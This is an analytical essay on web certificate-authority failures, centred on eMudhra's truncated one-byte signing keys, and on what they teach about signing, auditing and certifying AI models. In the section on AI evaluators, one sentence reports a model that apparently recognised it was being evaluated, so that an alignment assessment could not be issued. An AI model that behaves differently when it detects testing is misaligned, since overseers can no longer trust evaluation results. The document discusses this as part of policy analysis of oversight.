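CAs create their most important keys at a key ceremony, a session where several people follow a written procedure so that no one person can copy or swap a key. CAs normally use a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates private keys and signs with them internally, so in ordinary use the keys never leave it.

eMudhra held such a ceremony on 30 April 2025 and generated 16 intermediate keys. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) draws on the company's incident report to reconstruct what went wrong. eMudhra wanted to move the keys to another manufacturer's HSMs in the United States and Europe. Because HSMs from different makers exchange keys only in limited ways, its staff had written a Python script to encrypt each key for transport and decrypt it at the other end. The session on 30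 April included a practice run, for which the company had approved switching off the HSM's certified security mode.

After the practice run, the script read each private key out of the HSM into an ordinary computer's memory and rebuilt the key from that copy. For the eight elliptic-curve keys, a faulty line of code kept only the first byte. The HSM now had an intact key and a corrupted one with almost identical labels, and the company sent the corrupted one for certification.

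In an elliptic-curve system, everyone starts from the same public point G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is

Q = d × G,

which means G added to itself d times under the curve's special rule for addition. Computing Q from d is quick. Getting back from Q to d is impractical, provided that d is large and random. On the curve that eMudhra used, called P-384, a sound key has 384 random bits, or roughly 10¹¹⁵ possible values. Shortcuts exist, but the best general method for an ordinary computer still needs about the square root of that number, or more than 10⁵⁷ steps.

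A one-byte private key has only 255 possible values, because zero is not valid. An attacker can compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered all eight keys this way on a laptop in less than a second. The largest key was 237, and one was 4, so the fourth trial found it.

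Six of the eight keys could certify websites. The other two, 66 and 237, could certify software publishers, so anyone who computed them could have made malicious software look like it came from a trusted company. Those two are the most like a stolen model-signing key.

### A missed warning and two audits

A private key of 4 produces signatures that verify, and its public key is a valid point on the curve, so the eight certificates passed automated format checks. The company also passed two annual audits after creating them. The Hacker News reports that nobody at the ceremony tested the strength of the keys or compared the certified key with the one first generated.

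Within weeks, on 29 May 2025, staff manually generated revocation lists (signed lists of the certificates a CA has withdrawn) for six intermediates, and the signatures did not verify. In a report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the public tracker where CAs explain their failures, eMudhra said that it had used the wrong private key because of insufficient verification. It signed the lists again with the keys that matched the certificates, but those were the weak keys. The "wrong" keys were presumably the original, strong ones. The fault might have been discovered in June 2025 if anyone had asked why each intermediate had two keys.

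The company's other public report about that day's work, *eMudhra* (naveen.ml, 2025), concerned paperwork. The company generated a CA certificate on 30 April and published it two days later than Mozilla's policy allowed. Outsiders can easily see and measure such a delay. In principle, they could have seen a weak key just as easily, since the certificate contained the public key, but nobody was looking for one.

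Audits of key ceremonies mostly check procedure. One audit report, published by eMudhra's certificate brand emSign, covers a different ceremony at which the company created root keys. The auditor describes reviewing the plan, reading the detailed key-generation scripts and testing the controls that protected the keys. Such an audit can show that people followed a sensible plan, but it can easily miss a defective number that the plan produced. The Unmitigated Risk essay adds that accountants rather than security specialists usually do this work, using samples of evidence supplied by the company that is paying them.

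### From the first report to withdrawal

A researcher known as Wayne reported the keys to the root programs on Saturday 17 October 2026. eMudhra says Wayne reportedly had help from AI tools. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that Wayne proved access to the keys by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight, without issuing a false certificate. MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* and *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, by Mozilla's Jackson, give the times of the first responses.

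| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, by 19:45 | Chrome blocks the six website intermediates |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes all eight, within 14 hours of confirming the problem |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and Sectigo revokes its own certificates for the same keys |
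| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla announces the compromise and removes the root above them from the list that other software copies |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it will leave the web certificate business |
| Early November | eMudhra revokes eight more intermediates |

In May 2025 another CA, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight keys from one of its own roots. A cross-signature is a second certificate for the same key from a different issuer, which lets software accept the key without having the first issuer's root. Removing eMudhra's root was therefore not enough to disable the keys everywhere. Sectigo could also have run the 255 trials before signing, and would have found the fault 17 months earlier.

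Seven of the eight intermediates never went into production, and the eighth had issued nothing. The public logs of web certificates contain no entries for them, and the main browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs, so people using those browsers were probably safe. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other software, much of which doesn't check the logs. The logs are also weak evidence that the two software-signing keys weren't misused, because CAs don't normally log that kind of certificate.

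eMudhra's account of the damage then changed, much as the Dutch government's had. On 19 October it wrote that the other eight keys from the ceremony, which used the older RSA algorithm, had taken a different path through the script and were unaffected. Browser makers kept asking. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) complains that the answers did not show convincingly that the risk stopped at the eight known keys. They turned out to have good reason to ask. The RSA keys had gone through the same step, and although the script had not shortened them, their secret parts had been in an ordinary computer's memory. eMudhra could not show from its records how that computer had handled them, so it revoked those intermediates too. Four had been in production since May, and 195 certificates depended on the group.

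In a press release, eMudhra (2026) said that its board had voluntarily decided to withdraw from the certificate business. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the chairman blamed "social media amplification" and the cost of compliance, and said that the business brought in only 1% of revenue. The company's running statement on the incident is more contrite, and its leadership writes that "the flaw was ours" (eMudhra, 2026). About 30,800 certificates issued elsewhere under the same part of eMudhra's hierarchy needed replacing, although none of them was signed with the weak keys.

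On 30 October eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG to conduct an independent review. Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) also reports that a co-founder blamed human error and a script, and admitted that the company lacked adequate manual checks. The public explanation of the cause is eMudhra's own, so it deserves some caution, particularly because the company changed its account of the RSA keys. However, anyone can confirm that the first eight keys were weak by repeating the calculation.

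### The weakest of many issuers

eMudhra's web business was tiny, yet each of its six weak website keys could have certified a false copy of almost any site in the world. A simple sum shows why this arrangement is fragile. Suppose that 100 issuers can each certify any name, and that each has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay safe is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one fails is

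1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small figure. A site's owner can't reduce the danger by choosing a careful CA.

Now suppose that only a few issuers can sign for each name. The table gives the chance that, for a particular name, at least one of them is compromised.

| Issuers able to sign for the name | Within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
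| 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If 100 issuers can each issue certificates only for their own names, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is still 39%, but a failure affects only that issuer's customers instead of everyone. Real failures are not fully independent, because issuers share software and suppliers. The chance of at least one failure a year is therefore somewhat lower than 39%, and several issuers are more likely to fail together.

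Model certificates don't have to copy the web's arrangement. A key that signs one developer's models should not work for any other developer's. User software can enforce this by storing the expected signer for each name, which would come from the developer's list of permitted signers described in the previous section. This protection only works if the software is set up to check for that specific signer. If a company's servers accept any model whose signature chains up to a particular commercial CA, every customer of that CA can sign a model that the servers will load. IBM's instructions for Granite 5.0 avoid this by having users compare the fingerprints of the specific certificates.

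A key's scope can also limit the kinds of statement it can sign. A developer might use one key to sign the model files it publishes and another to sign test results, so that a thief who breaks into the testing team's systems can't sign a doctored model as an official release. An evaluator's key should be valid only for test results.

Having fewer trusted keys also helps. The seven unused eMudhra intermediates benefited no customers, but each was as dangerous as one in regular use. A publisher should not ask users to trust a key before the publisher needs it, except for one or two spares kept in secure storage.

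### Storing keys and controlling their use

Web CAs usually keep the root key offline. A CA needs it only to certify a new intermediate key, perhaps once a year, so the root key can otherwise stay in a safe, on a device with no network connection. If someone steals an intermediate key, the CA uses the root key to certify a replacement, and users who already accept the root don't have to change anything.

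Offline roots would also work well for AI models. A developer could keep its root key in a safe, use it to certify a new release key each year, and sign its models with the release key. Users would store only the root's public key. But keeping the root key offline doesn't prevent its owner from certifying a bad key. eMudhra reports no compromise of its root keys, yet all eight weak intermediates chained to one of its roots.

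An HSM that blocks key export prevents an intruder who breaks into a server from copying the key, so the intruder can no longer sign once the owner shuts them out. eMudhra's HSMs worked correctly, but the company's staff took the keys out of them. A publisher with two sites can avoid exporting keys by generating a separate key at each site and certifying both. It also needs fewer backups than it might think, because it can replace a lost release key as long as it still has the root.

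HSMs don't protect well against misuse. An intruder who controls the system connected to the HSM can make it sign anything, as DigiNotar's case suggests. The Unmitigated Risk essay proposes splitting a CA into two programs that run in separate sealed environments. The first examines the request, applies the rules and signs an approval. The second holds the signing key and, before using it, checks that the first is running the expected code, that the approval is fresh, and that the request matches what the first approved. An HSM or similar device releases the key only to versions of the signing program on a short public list, so altered software doesn't get the key, even if an operator installed it for an innocent reason.

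The essay acknowledges that current secure hardware has real weaknesses, so the proposal does not guarantee protection against intruders. It also would not have helped against the registry hijacks of September 2026, when correct software looked up false records. Separating approval from signing still seems worth the effort for an issuer that signs constantly and automatically, such as a hub that signs every upload.

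Most model developers can have people approve every signature, since a developer may publish only a few models a year. A large CA issues too many certificates for this. The developer can require two employees to be present for each signature, compare the manifest's hash on two separate computers, and lock the HSM away again afterwards. This is slow, but an hour's delay is short compared with the months spent training a model.

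### Independent checks and several signers

The easiest lesson to apply from eMudhra is to test new keys with software that did not create them. Trying all values of d up to, say, a million takes little time and would have caught all eight. But that test detects only one kind of mistake. A faulty random number generator could produce keys that look large but are easy to guess because it can generate only a few different ones.

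A more general check is for a second person to record a hash of the public key when the HSM generates the key pair. Before the root signs anything, that person compares the recorded hash with a hash of the key in the certificate request. eMudhra's original and rebuilt keys had different public halves, so this check would have revealed the mismatch whatever bug caused it. Many HSMs can also sign a statement that they generated a key internally and have never exported it. A root's owner can require this statement, and so can a second CA before it cross-signs.

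Requiring two independent signatures changes the weakest-issuer sum completely. If each signer has a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise, the chance that both are compromised is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. This is only for users whose software demands both signatures. If it accepts either one, a second signer makes matters slightly worse, with a risk of about 1% instead of 0.5%.

Requiring two signatures also means that the loss of either key stops new releases. Accepting any two signatures out of three avoids this, with a risk of about one in 13,000 that two keys are compromised. These figures depend heavily on the compromises being independent. Suppose that one in ten compromises comes from a flaw in software that both signers use. The chance that both are compromised at once is then about one in 2,000, which is 20 times the estimate for two independent signers. Two keys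 made by the same script at the same ceremony, as eMudhra's were, would add very little protection. A better pair might be the developer and the hub, with different staff and equipment.

### Signing with a login

Sigstore, the service IBM used for earlier Granite models, lets a publisher sign models without keeping a long-lived key. To sign a model, a program on the publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which returns a signed token naming the account. Sigstore's own CA checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the account to the new public key. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log that shows when it was added, and discards the private key.

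A user who downloads the model a year later can still verify it. The software checks that the signature was made within the ten-minute period and that the certificate names the expected account and identity provider. The publisher has no signing key to store, back up or move between HSMs, so a thief who searches its computers won't find one.

The risk moves to the publisher's account, because anyone who takes it over can sign as the publisher for as long as they control it. Someone who controls the identity provider can issue tokens for any of its accounts, and an intruder in Sigstore's CA could certify a false identity. If the account, the identity provider and the CA each had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the same as a single well-kept key, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 1.5%. Publishers can lower the risk to the account by using a hardware login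 device and an account that they use for nothing else. Often a build system signs instead of a person. An automated workflow in a code repository then in effect takes the place of the account, and anyone who can edit the workflow can sign.

Users verifying a Sigstore signature have to specify which account they expect it to come from. Anyone with an email address can get a valid Sigstore certificate, so a check that accepts any Sigstore signature shows only that the signer logged in to some account.

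Whether Sigstore is safer than keeping a signing key depends mainly on who is signing. A small team without Sigstore would probably keep its key in a file on somebody's laptop, and a well-protected login is clearly safer than that. A large developer with an HSM, an offline root and a few releases a year has less to gain, and would come to depend on two outside organisations. Sigstore also still relies on long-lived keys for its own CA and log. Its founders divided control of the root among five keyholders, any three of whom can approve a change.

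### Signatures that outlast their algorithms

A web certificate lasts months, so an ageing signature algorithm can be retired by letting old certificates expire. Models stay in use much longer. People still download GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and someone in the 2030s may need to verify the signature on a model published today.

If someone finds a fast way to compute d from Q, every sound elliptic-curve key becomes as weak as eMudhra's were. An attacker could take a developer's old public key, compute the private key, and sign a doctored copy of an old model with an old date. Both the forged and the genuine signatures would then verify. A large enough quantum computer could recover private keys this way for both elliptic-curve and RSA.

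A mathematical discovery could break elliptic-curve and RSA signatures before quantum computers do. It could also break a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to resist quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption method that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering for its post-quantum standards. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. NIST's 2024 draft plan would rule out elliptic-curve and RSA signatures after 2035, so a model publisher would be unwise to rely on either for ten years.

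Large post-quantum signatures are less of a problem for models than for websites. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of about 3,300 bytes at its middle strength, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference matters for a busy web server, which sends signatures with every new connection, but it is negligible next to model weights of several gigabytes. Publishers can even use SLH-DSA, a slower standard with signatures of roughly 8,000 bytes or more, whose security rests only on hash functions. It is a good choice for a root key that signs once a year and must stay secure for a long time.

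Software support is the harder part. In 2025 Sigstore's shared message format listed two security levels of ML-DSA, with a warning that they were experimental and not yet fully functional. Before switching, a publisher should test the whole path, including the HSM, the signing program and the software its users run to check signatures.

In the meantime, a publisher can sign the same manifest with both the old and the new algorithm. Updated software should require both signatures, so a forger would have to break two unrelated algorithms. Software that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, so the publisher needs to announce a date after which users should refuse the old signature by itself.

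Models already in circulation don't need new files, because known quantum attacks weaken the hashes in a manifest far less than they weaken elliptic-curve signatures. The publisher can sign the existing manifest again with a new key, as long as it can still tell the real manifest from a forgery. It should also get an independent timestamp, protected by a post-quantum signature, to show that the manifest existed before the old signature algorithm was broken.

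Each change of algorithm requires new keys, new scripts and another ceremony, perhaps in a hurry. A procedure that works for one algorithm may fail for the next: eMudhra's script ruined its elliptic-curve keys but left its RSA keys at full length. The second person who compares the keys at the ceremony is most useful when the algorithm changes.

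## Who pays issuers, audits them and removes them

Careful checks and well-guarded keys cost money, and an issuer's customers can't easily tell whether it has spent enough on them. On the web, a site's owner chooses and pays the CA, but visitors bear most of the harm from a false certificate. DigiNotar's fraudulent certificate for Google harmed Gmail users in Iran, although neither they nor Google had chosen or paid DigiNotar.

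In a well-balanced market, according to *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018), money and trust flow in the same direction, so people can answer a betrayal by refusing to pay. A visitor to a website pays the CA nothing and has nothing to withhold. The paper adapts a formula from research on corruption:

tension between incentives = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

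The terms have no units, so they serve as a checklist rather than a calculation. CAs do badly on at least two of the three. They have wide discretion because they can issue certificates without anyone's approval, and the people they harm have no way to hold them accountable.

### What buyers of certificates pay for

Browsers accept a cheap certificate as readily as an expensive one of the same type. Buyers can't see how secure a CA is, and choosing a careful CA doesn't protect them from a careless one. Many observers therefore expected a price war in which CAs would cut spending on security. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues tested this in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, using price lists from February 2013 and about 1.5 million valid certificates from a 2010 scan of the internet.

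| Type of certificate | What the CA checks | Lowest price | Average | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain validated (DV) | Control of the domain | $0 | $81 | $249 |
| Organisation validated (OV) | Also the organisation's identity | $38 | $258 | $1,172 |
| Extended validation (EV) | Also further business details | $100 | $622 | $1,520 |

Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had more than three-quarters of the certificate market. There was no price war, and expensive brands sold well. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of the leaders' price for EV certificates but had only about 5% of that market. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. US regulators then called a market highly concentrated at 2,500, which is the score for four equal firms (4 × 25²). The whole certificate market scored 2,729, and the EV market scored 5,343.

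Large companies told the researchers that they were paying for help managing thousands of certificates and for a well-known brand that would shield them from blame if something went wrong. They knew that intruders had hacked three of the four market leaders, but they expected browser makers to hesitate before removing a leader. They were therefore also paying for a CA that was unlikely to be punished, which made them unlikely to have to replace all their certificates in a rush. DigiNotar's customers had to replace tens of thousands in about a week.

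CAs also advertised warranties for users who suffered fraud because of a wrongly issued certificate. As far as Asghari and colleagues could tell, no CA had ever paid a user under one.

These prices ignore resellers' discounts, and the market has since changed. Let's Encrypt, which is funded by donations and sponsorship, has issued free certificates since 2015. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, found that it had issued 61% of the certificates in a large sample of web addresses. By November 2026 its share was 67.5%, according to W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026), with GlobalSign second at 22.1%. Let's Encrypt has no sales to protect, which removes one temptation, but it is also far harder to do without than Symantec was.

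### Auditors whom the issuer hires

Root programs require every CA to undergo regular audits. *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, 2023) cites an interviewee who said these can cost up to $150,000 a year. The CA chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that Unmitigated Risk (2024) compares to those behind the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals. DigiNotar had passed its audits, although investigators later found that it had skipped 30 critical software updates and ran no antivirus program. eMudhra passed two audits after creating weak keys.

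A rough calculation shows why an auditor might go easy on a client. Suppose the fee is $150,000 a year, the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, and reporting a serious fault would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. The report then costs the auditor an expected

0.5 × 5 × $150,000 = $375,000.

If an unreported fault has only a 5% chance of being discovered later, the auditor would have to lose more than $7.5 million on discovery for silence to cost more, on average, than reporting. Many auditors would report the fault anyway out of professional duty, but they have a financial incentive not to.

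If the company being audited doesn't pick its auditor, the auditor loses little future business by reporting honestly. If outsiders can inspect the evidence, they are more likely to discover a false report. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the trial, published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

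On the web, audits have not been the main way to discover faults. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* analyses 1,690 compliance incidents on Mozilla's public tracker between 2014 and 2025. Root programs found 52% of them, outsiders using automated tools found 14%, and the CAs themselves found 9%, despite having full access to their own systems. The figures come from a firm that the blog's author is helping to build, and they exclude faults that CAs found and fixed without disclosing them.

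### What it took to remove an issuer

For years, browser makers seldom punished a CA when unauthorised certificates were discovered. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* counted 193 occasions of unauthorised issuance, but only 13 certificates that Mozilla removed or stopped trusting between 2008 and mid-2017. None of the CAs Mozilla acted against was among the ten largest. Browser makers have since removed larger CAs.

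| Issuer | Fault | Who found it | Who acted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | Backdated certificates and a concealed takeover | GitHub reported a bad certificate; Mozilla, Google and volunteers found the rest | Apple, Mozilla, Google | About two months in 2016 from GitHub's report to Mozilla's decision |
| Symantec | Certificates for domains it didn't control, and poor supervision of partners | Google in 2015, an outside researcher in 2017 | Google, Mozilla | Three years, from September 2015 to October 2018 |
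| Entrust | Repeated rule-breaking and late revocation | Root programs and other readers of the public tracker | Google, then Mozilla | Under four months in 2024 from the last big incident to Google's decision |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | A year of "concerning behavior" | Chrome's root program | Google | Two months' notice, in 2025 |
| eMudhra | Guessable keys, then unconvincing answers | An outside researcher | Mozilla, Google, Apple, Microsoft | Hours for the first blocks in 2026; a month for Chrome's cut-off of the remaining root |

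WoSign, a Chinese CA, had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli one. From January 2016 the rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function that researchers expected attackers to break. WoSign kept issuing some, backdated to December 2015. The issuer writes the date in a certificate, so browsers could not detect the backdating.

Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for other people's domains, including Google's. Google first made Symantec record all its new certificates in public logs. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more bad certificates, which came from partners that Symantec allowed to check domains on its behalf. Comodo had stopped letting resellers check domains after intruders used their accounts in 2011, and SSLMate lists Symantec's failure to do the same among the reasons for Symantec's removal. Symantec and its other brands had issued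 about a third of the web's certificates in 2013, so a sudden block would have put warnings on a large part of the web. Chrome refused the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert.

Entrust's conduct after a mistake decided its case. It was late to revoke more than 26,000 faulty EV certificates, according to daily.dev. The certificates lacked a required link to a policy document, which endangered nobody. CAs often argue that mass revocation is too harsh for such errors, and Unmitigated Risk interprets this as wanting to break their own policies without consequences. That seems a little unfair, since replacing thousands of working certificates is a real burden on site owners. But Entrust had broken promises it made after earlier incidents, and browser makers could not tell whether it would act faster when a fault was dangerous.

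Of the 16 removals in the Observatory's data, 14 involved failures in how the CA managed compliance, and ten followed a documented series of incidents. The median time from first incident to removal was 3.2 years. Comodo, by contrast, revoked its nine fraudulent certificates immediately in 2011 and was not removed. Its size probably helped too, so the comparison with DigiNotar, which was small and kept silent, can't show how much Comodo's candour helped.

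Browser makers got better at removing large issuers by setting a cut-off date. The browser keeps accepting certificates issued before that date and refuses later ones, so site owners can move to another CA at their next renewal and visitors see no warnings. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) gives 31 July 2025 as the date for Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary. The Chrome Root Program chose 16 November 2026 for eMudhra's remaining root.

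A cut-off date works only if the issuer can't backdate certificates. Mozilla relied on the dates inside WoSign's certificates and threatened to remove WoSign immediately if it falsified any more dates. Chrome now uses a certificate's earliest timestamp from a public log instead. Zeltser observes in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* that the industry got through Entrust's removal without a crisis.

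Lesser penalties are rarer. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* suggests barring a misbehaving CA from certifying names under .com, .net and .org, and limiting new CAs at first to about 100 less established domain endings. This would limit the damage a CA could do while it proved itself. An evaluator of AI models could similarly begin with general knowledge tests and earn the right to certify resistance to attack.

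A cut-off date needs adapting for model certificates. It suits signatures on files, because an issuer's later carelessness doesn't alter a file it signed properly years before. But if an evaluator turns out to have been running its tests badly, its old results are as doubtful as its new ones, and someone has to repeat the tests.

### Why browsers could enforce the rules

CAs had no common rules for about their first ten years. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on requirements, grew out of a 2005 meeting. One participant described that meeting to Grindal and colleagues as a plan to "kill DV Certs", the cheap certificates that were undercutting established CAs. Rules for all web certificates took effect only in July 2012, after the DigiNotar scandal.

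The rules became enforceable because browser makers ship the trust store. No site owner will pay for a certificate that triggers a browser warning, so removing a CA from the store ends its web business without a court case or a fine. The removal reaches users through a software update, so they don't have to do anything.

Browser makers also don't live on fees from CAs. Their income depends on people using the web, which fraud discourages. Google runs a CA, and Google and Mozilla have both sponsored Let's Encrypt, so Grindal and colleagues are too generous when they write that browser makers do not participate in the CA market. Google's CA appears in their own market figures. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* criticizes browser makers for having in effect become "their own watchmen". The better argument for their independence is that certificates bring in little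 of their revenue, so they have little to lose by offending a CA.

Public incident reports supply the evidence. In July 2026 the Chrome Root Program told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that some of its intermediates broke a rule. The company's representative then opened a report on Mozilla's tracker, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), which gave the time of Chrome's notice to the minute. Anyone can question a CA on the tracker. *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (2025) summarises a meeting where participants discussed the need for CAs to reply within seven days, though some found it hard to tell which comments were questions. After a few years, the tracker holds a record of whether a CA keeps its promises.

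This supervision is limited. Mozilla's staff took part in 79% of incident discussions in 2017 but only 8% by 2025, when Chrome's staff took part in 18%. The number of incidents roughly doubled over the same period. Microsoft, which had the largest trust store with 346 roots, had made no recorded comment in 11 years. It has also trusted CAs that stricter programs left out, including Fina, a Croatian CA that issued 12 unauthorised certificates for a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. An outside researcher discovered the certificates in September 2025. They put users at risk if their software relied on Microsoft's list.

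### The power of a few companies

In 2023 Apple, Google and Microsoft platforms accounted for about 90% of browser use. The CA/Browser Forum had 55 voting CAs and 11 voting browser makers, and neither site owners nor users had a vote. Browser makers can also act outside the Forum. In 2019 CAs voted down a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to about 13 months, and Apple imposed the limit on its own the next year.

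DigiCert, one of the largest commercial CAs, has had to reorganise around Chrome's rules. Its *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) explains that Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots in July 2026 because they were not reserved for websites. From September 2027 Chrome will allow each CA only two active web roots, so DigiCert is moving its customers to newer ones. Neither change was a punishment, and both may make the web safer, but they show how much one company can decide for everybody else.

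A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from CAs that European authorities have approved. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that it could stop browsers from quickly removing a dangerous CA.

A more radical answer is to let users decide. In 2011 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, a Firefox add-on that worked without CAs. The user picked several notaries, which were servers run by organisations in different places. When the user opened a site, the browser asked the notaries which certificate they received from it, and accepted the site if enough of them received the same one. A user who lost faith in a notary could drop it and still reach every site, whereas someone who removes a large CA from a browser gets warnings on every site that uses it.

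Convergence would probably have protected the Gmail users in Iran, because notaries elsewhere would have seen Google's real certificate. It would not have stopped the registry hijacks of September 2026, because the false records were visible from everywhere. Its main weakness was that it relied on users to choose their notaries. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, objected in 2011 that almost nobody would change the defaults, so the browser maker that chose them would hold the same power as before.

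That objection is weaker for AI models. A hospital or bank that uses a handful of models can decide whose certificates it accepts, much as in CoSAI's guidance, and review the decision each year. Individuals will mostly keep the defaults, so someone still has to choose good ones. Chrome's approach is a compromise, since a company can explicitly trust a root that Chrome has dropped.

### Developers, evaluators and auditors of AI

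When NVIDIA or IBM signs its own model files, its interests match the user's fairly well. A doctored copy under its name would damage the company, so it has good reason to protect its key. Their interests no longer match when a developer signs statements about how its model behaves. The developer gains from a good safety result whether or not the result is sound, and it decides which tests to publish.

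Outside evaluators are more independent, but they depend on developers for access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund UK AISI. Both still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release or to read its full reasoning. A developer that dislikes a report can allow less time for the next evaluation or choose a different evaluator. Evaluators do sometimes refuse to oblige, as when one declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. But access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. A certificate should therefore disclose who paid, who granted access, and whether the developer could edit or block the result.

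Recent proposals would turn such testing into formal audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certificates and, if they could choose among competing certifiers, a reason to seek the most lenient one. People once expected similar competition among CAs, in the form of a price war.

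Under the EU's AI Act, developers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. Outside conformity assessment bodies examine some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. National authorities approve these bodies, check their independence and can withdraw approval, but the developer usually chooses and pays the body.

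None of this has been tested in practice for high-risk AI, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products. In medical devices, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while PIP used cheap industrial silicone and hid it before the inspectors' announced visits. Inspectors of AI systems should therefore arrive unannounced and test the version that customers use.

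### Who could do the browsers' job for AI

A root program for AI would decide which issuers' certificates to accept, and users' software would have to act on its decisions. The program would need to be independent of the issuers, technically able to refuse their certificates, and willing to refuse a major developer.

Model hubs can enforce an issuer's removal for open models. Hugging Face, for example, could withhold its badge from a discredited signer or block downloads. Its independence is doubtful, since its investors include Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. Google also owns the hub Kaggle, and NVIDIA owns NGC. Hubs need popular models more than the developers of those models need any one hub, and they cannot block a model that its developer offers only through its own service.

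Cloud providers are the closest technical equivalent to browsers, because they could check a model's certificate each time they load it, and they also sell access to many closed models. But their commercial position is nearly the opposite of a browser's, because they earn money from every model they sell. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three build their own models, so any of them acting as a root program would be judging its partners and competitors.

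Large buyers, such as governments, banks and hospital groups, pay for the models and suffer when the models fail, so the buyers who pay are also the ones who rely on the certificates. They can write a requirement into a contract and take their business elsewhere, but their weakness is inattention. For example, US federal agencies have long had to buy encryption products certified under a standard called FIPS 140. According to Unmitigated Risk, purchasing departments confirm that the certificate exists but rarely ask whether the vendor's shipped code matches what the laboratory examined.

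Insurers have money at stake. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* proposed replacing CAs with insurers, which would tell their customers which websites' certificates to trust and compensate them for mistakes. The paper concedes that many readers will doubt whether people would pay for this. For AI, an insurer could require certificates from issuers it respects as a condition of cover, and an insurer with many clients could afford to turn away a large developer. But it has no technical means of its own, and it would often be difficult to show that a false certificate caused a particular loss. Insurers might find it easier to exclude AI from their policies, or to write policies that are as hard to claim on as the CAs' warranties.

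Regulators don't depend on developers' fees, and they can reach closed services. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can order a general-purpose model off the EU market. But regulators work slowly, struggle to match developers' salaries, and may hesitate to harm a national champion. The Dutch government at first vouched for the certificates DigiNotar issued to it, partly because its services depended on them.

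No candidate passes on all three counts, but several bodies can share the work. Mozilla's list of roots is useful far beyond Firefox because makers of other software copy it. Large buyers could jointly fund a small organisation to keep a similar list of acceptable issuers, assign auditors and publish incident reports. Hubs and cloud providers would apply the list by default, and customers could change it for themselves. The organisation's willingness to refuse a major developer is the hardest part to plan for, since even browser makers took three years to fully stop trusting Symantec. The organisation should therefore agree on its penalties, including cut-off dates, before it has to judge a particular developer.

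## How transparency logs work and what they have caught on the web

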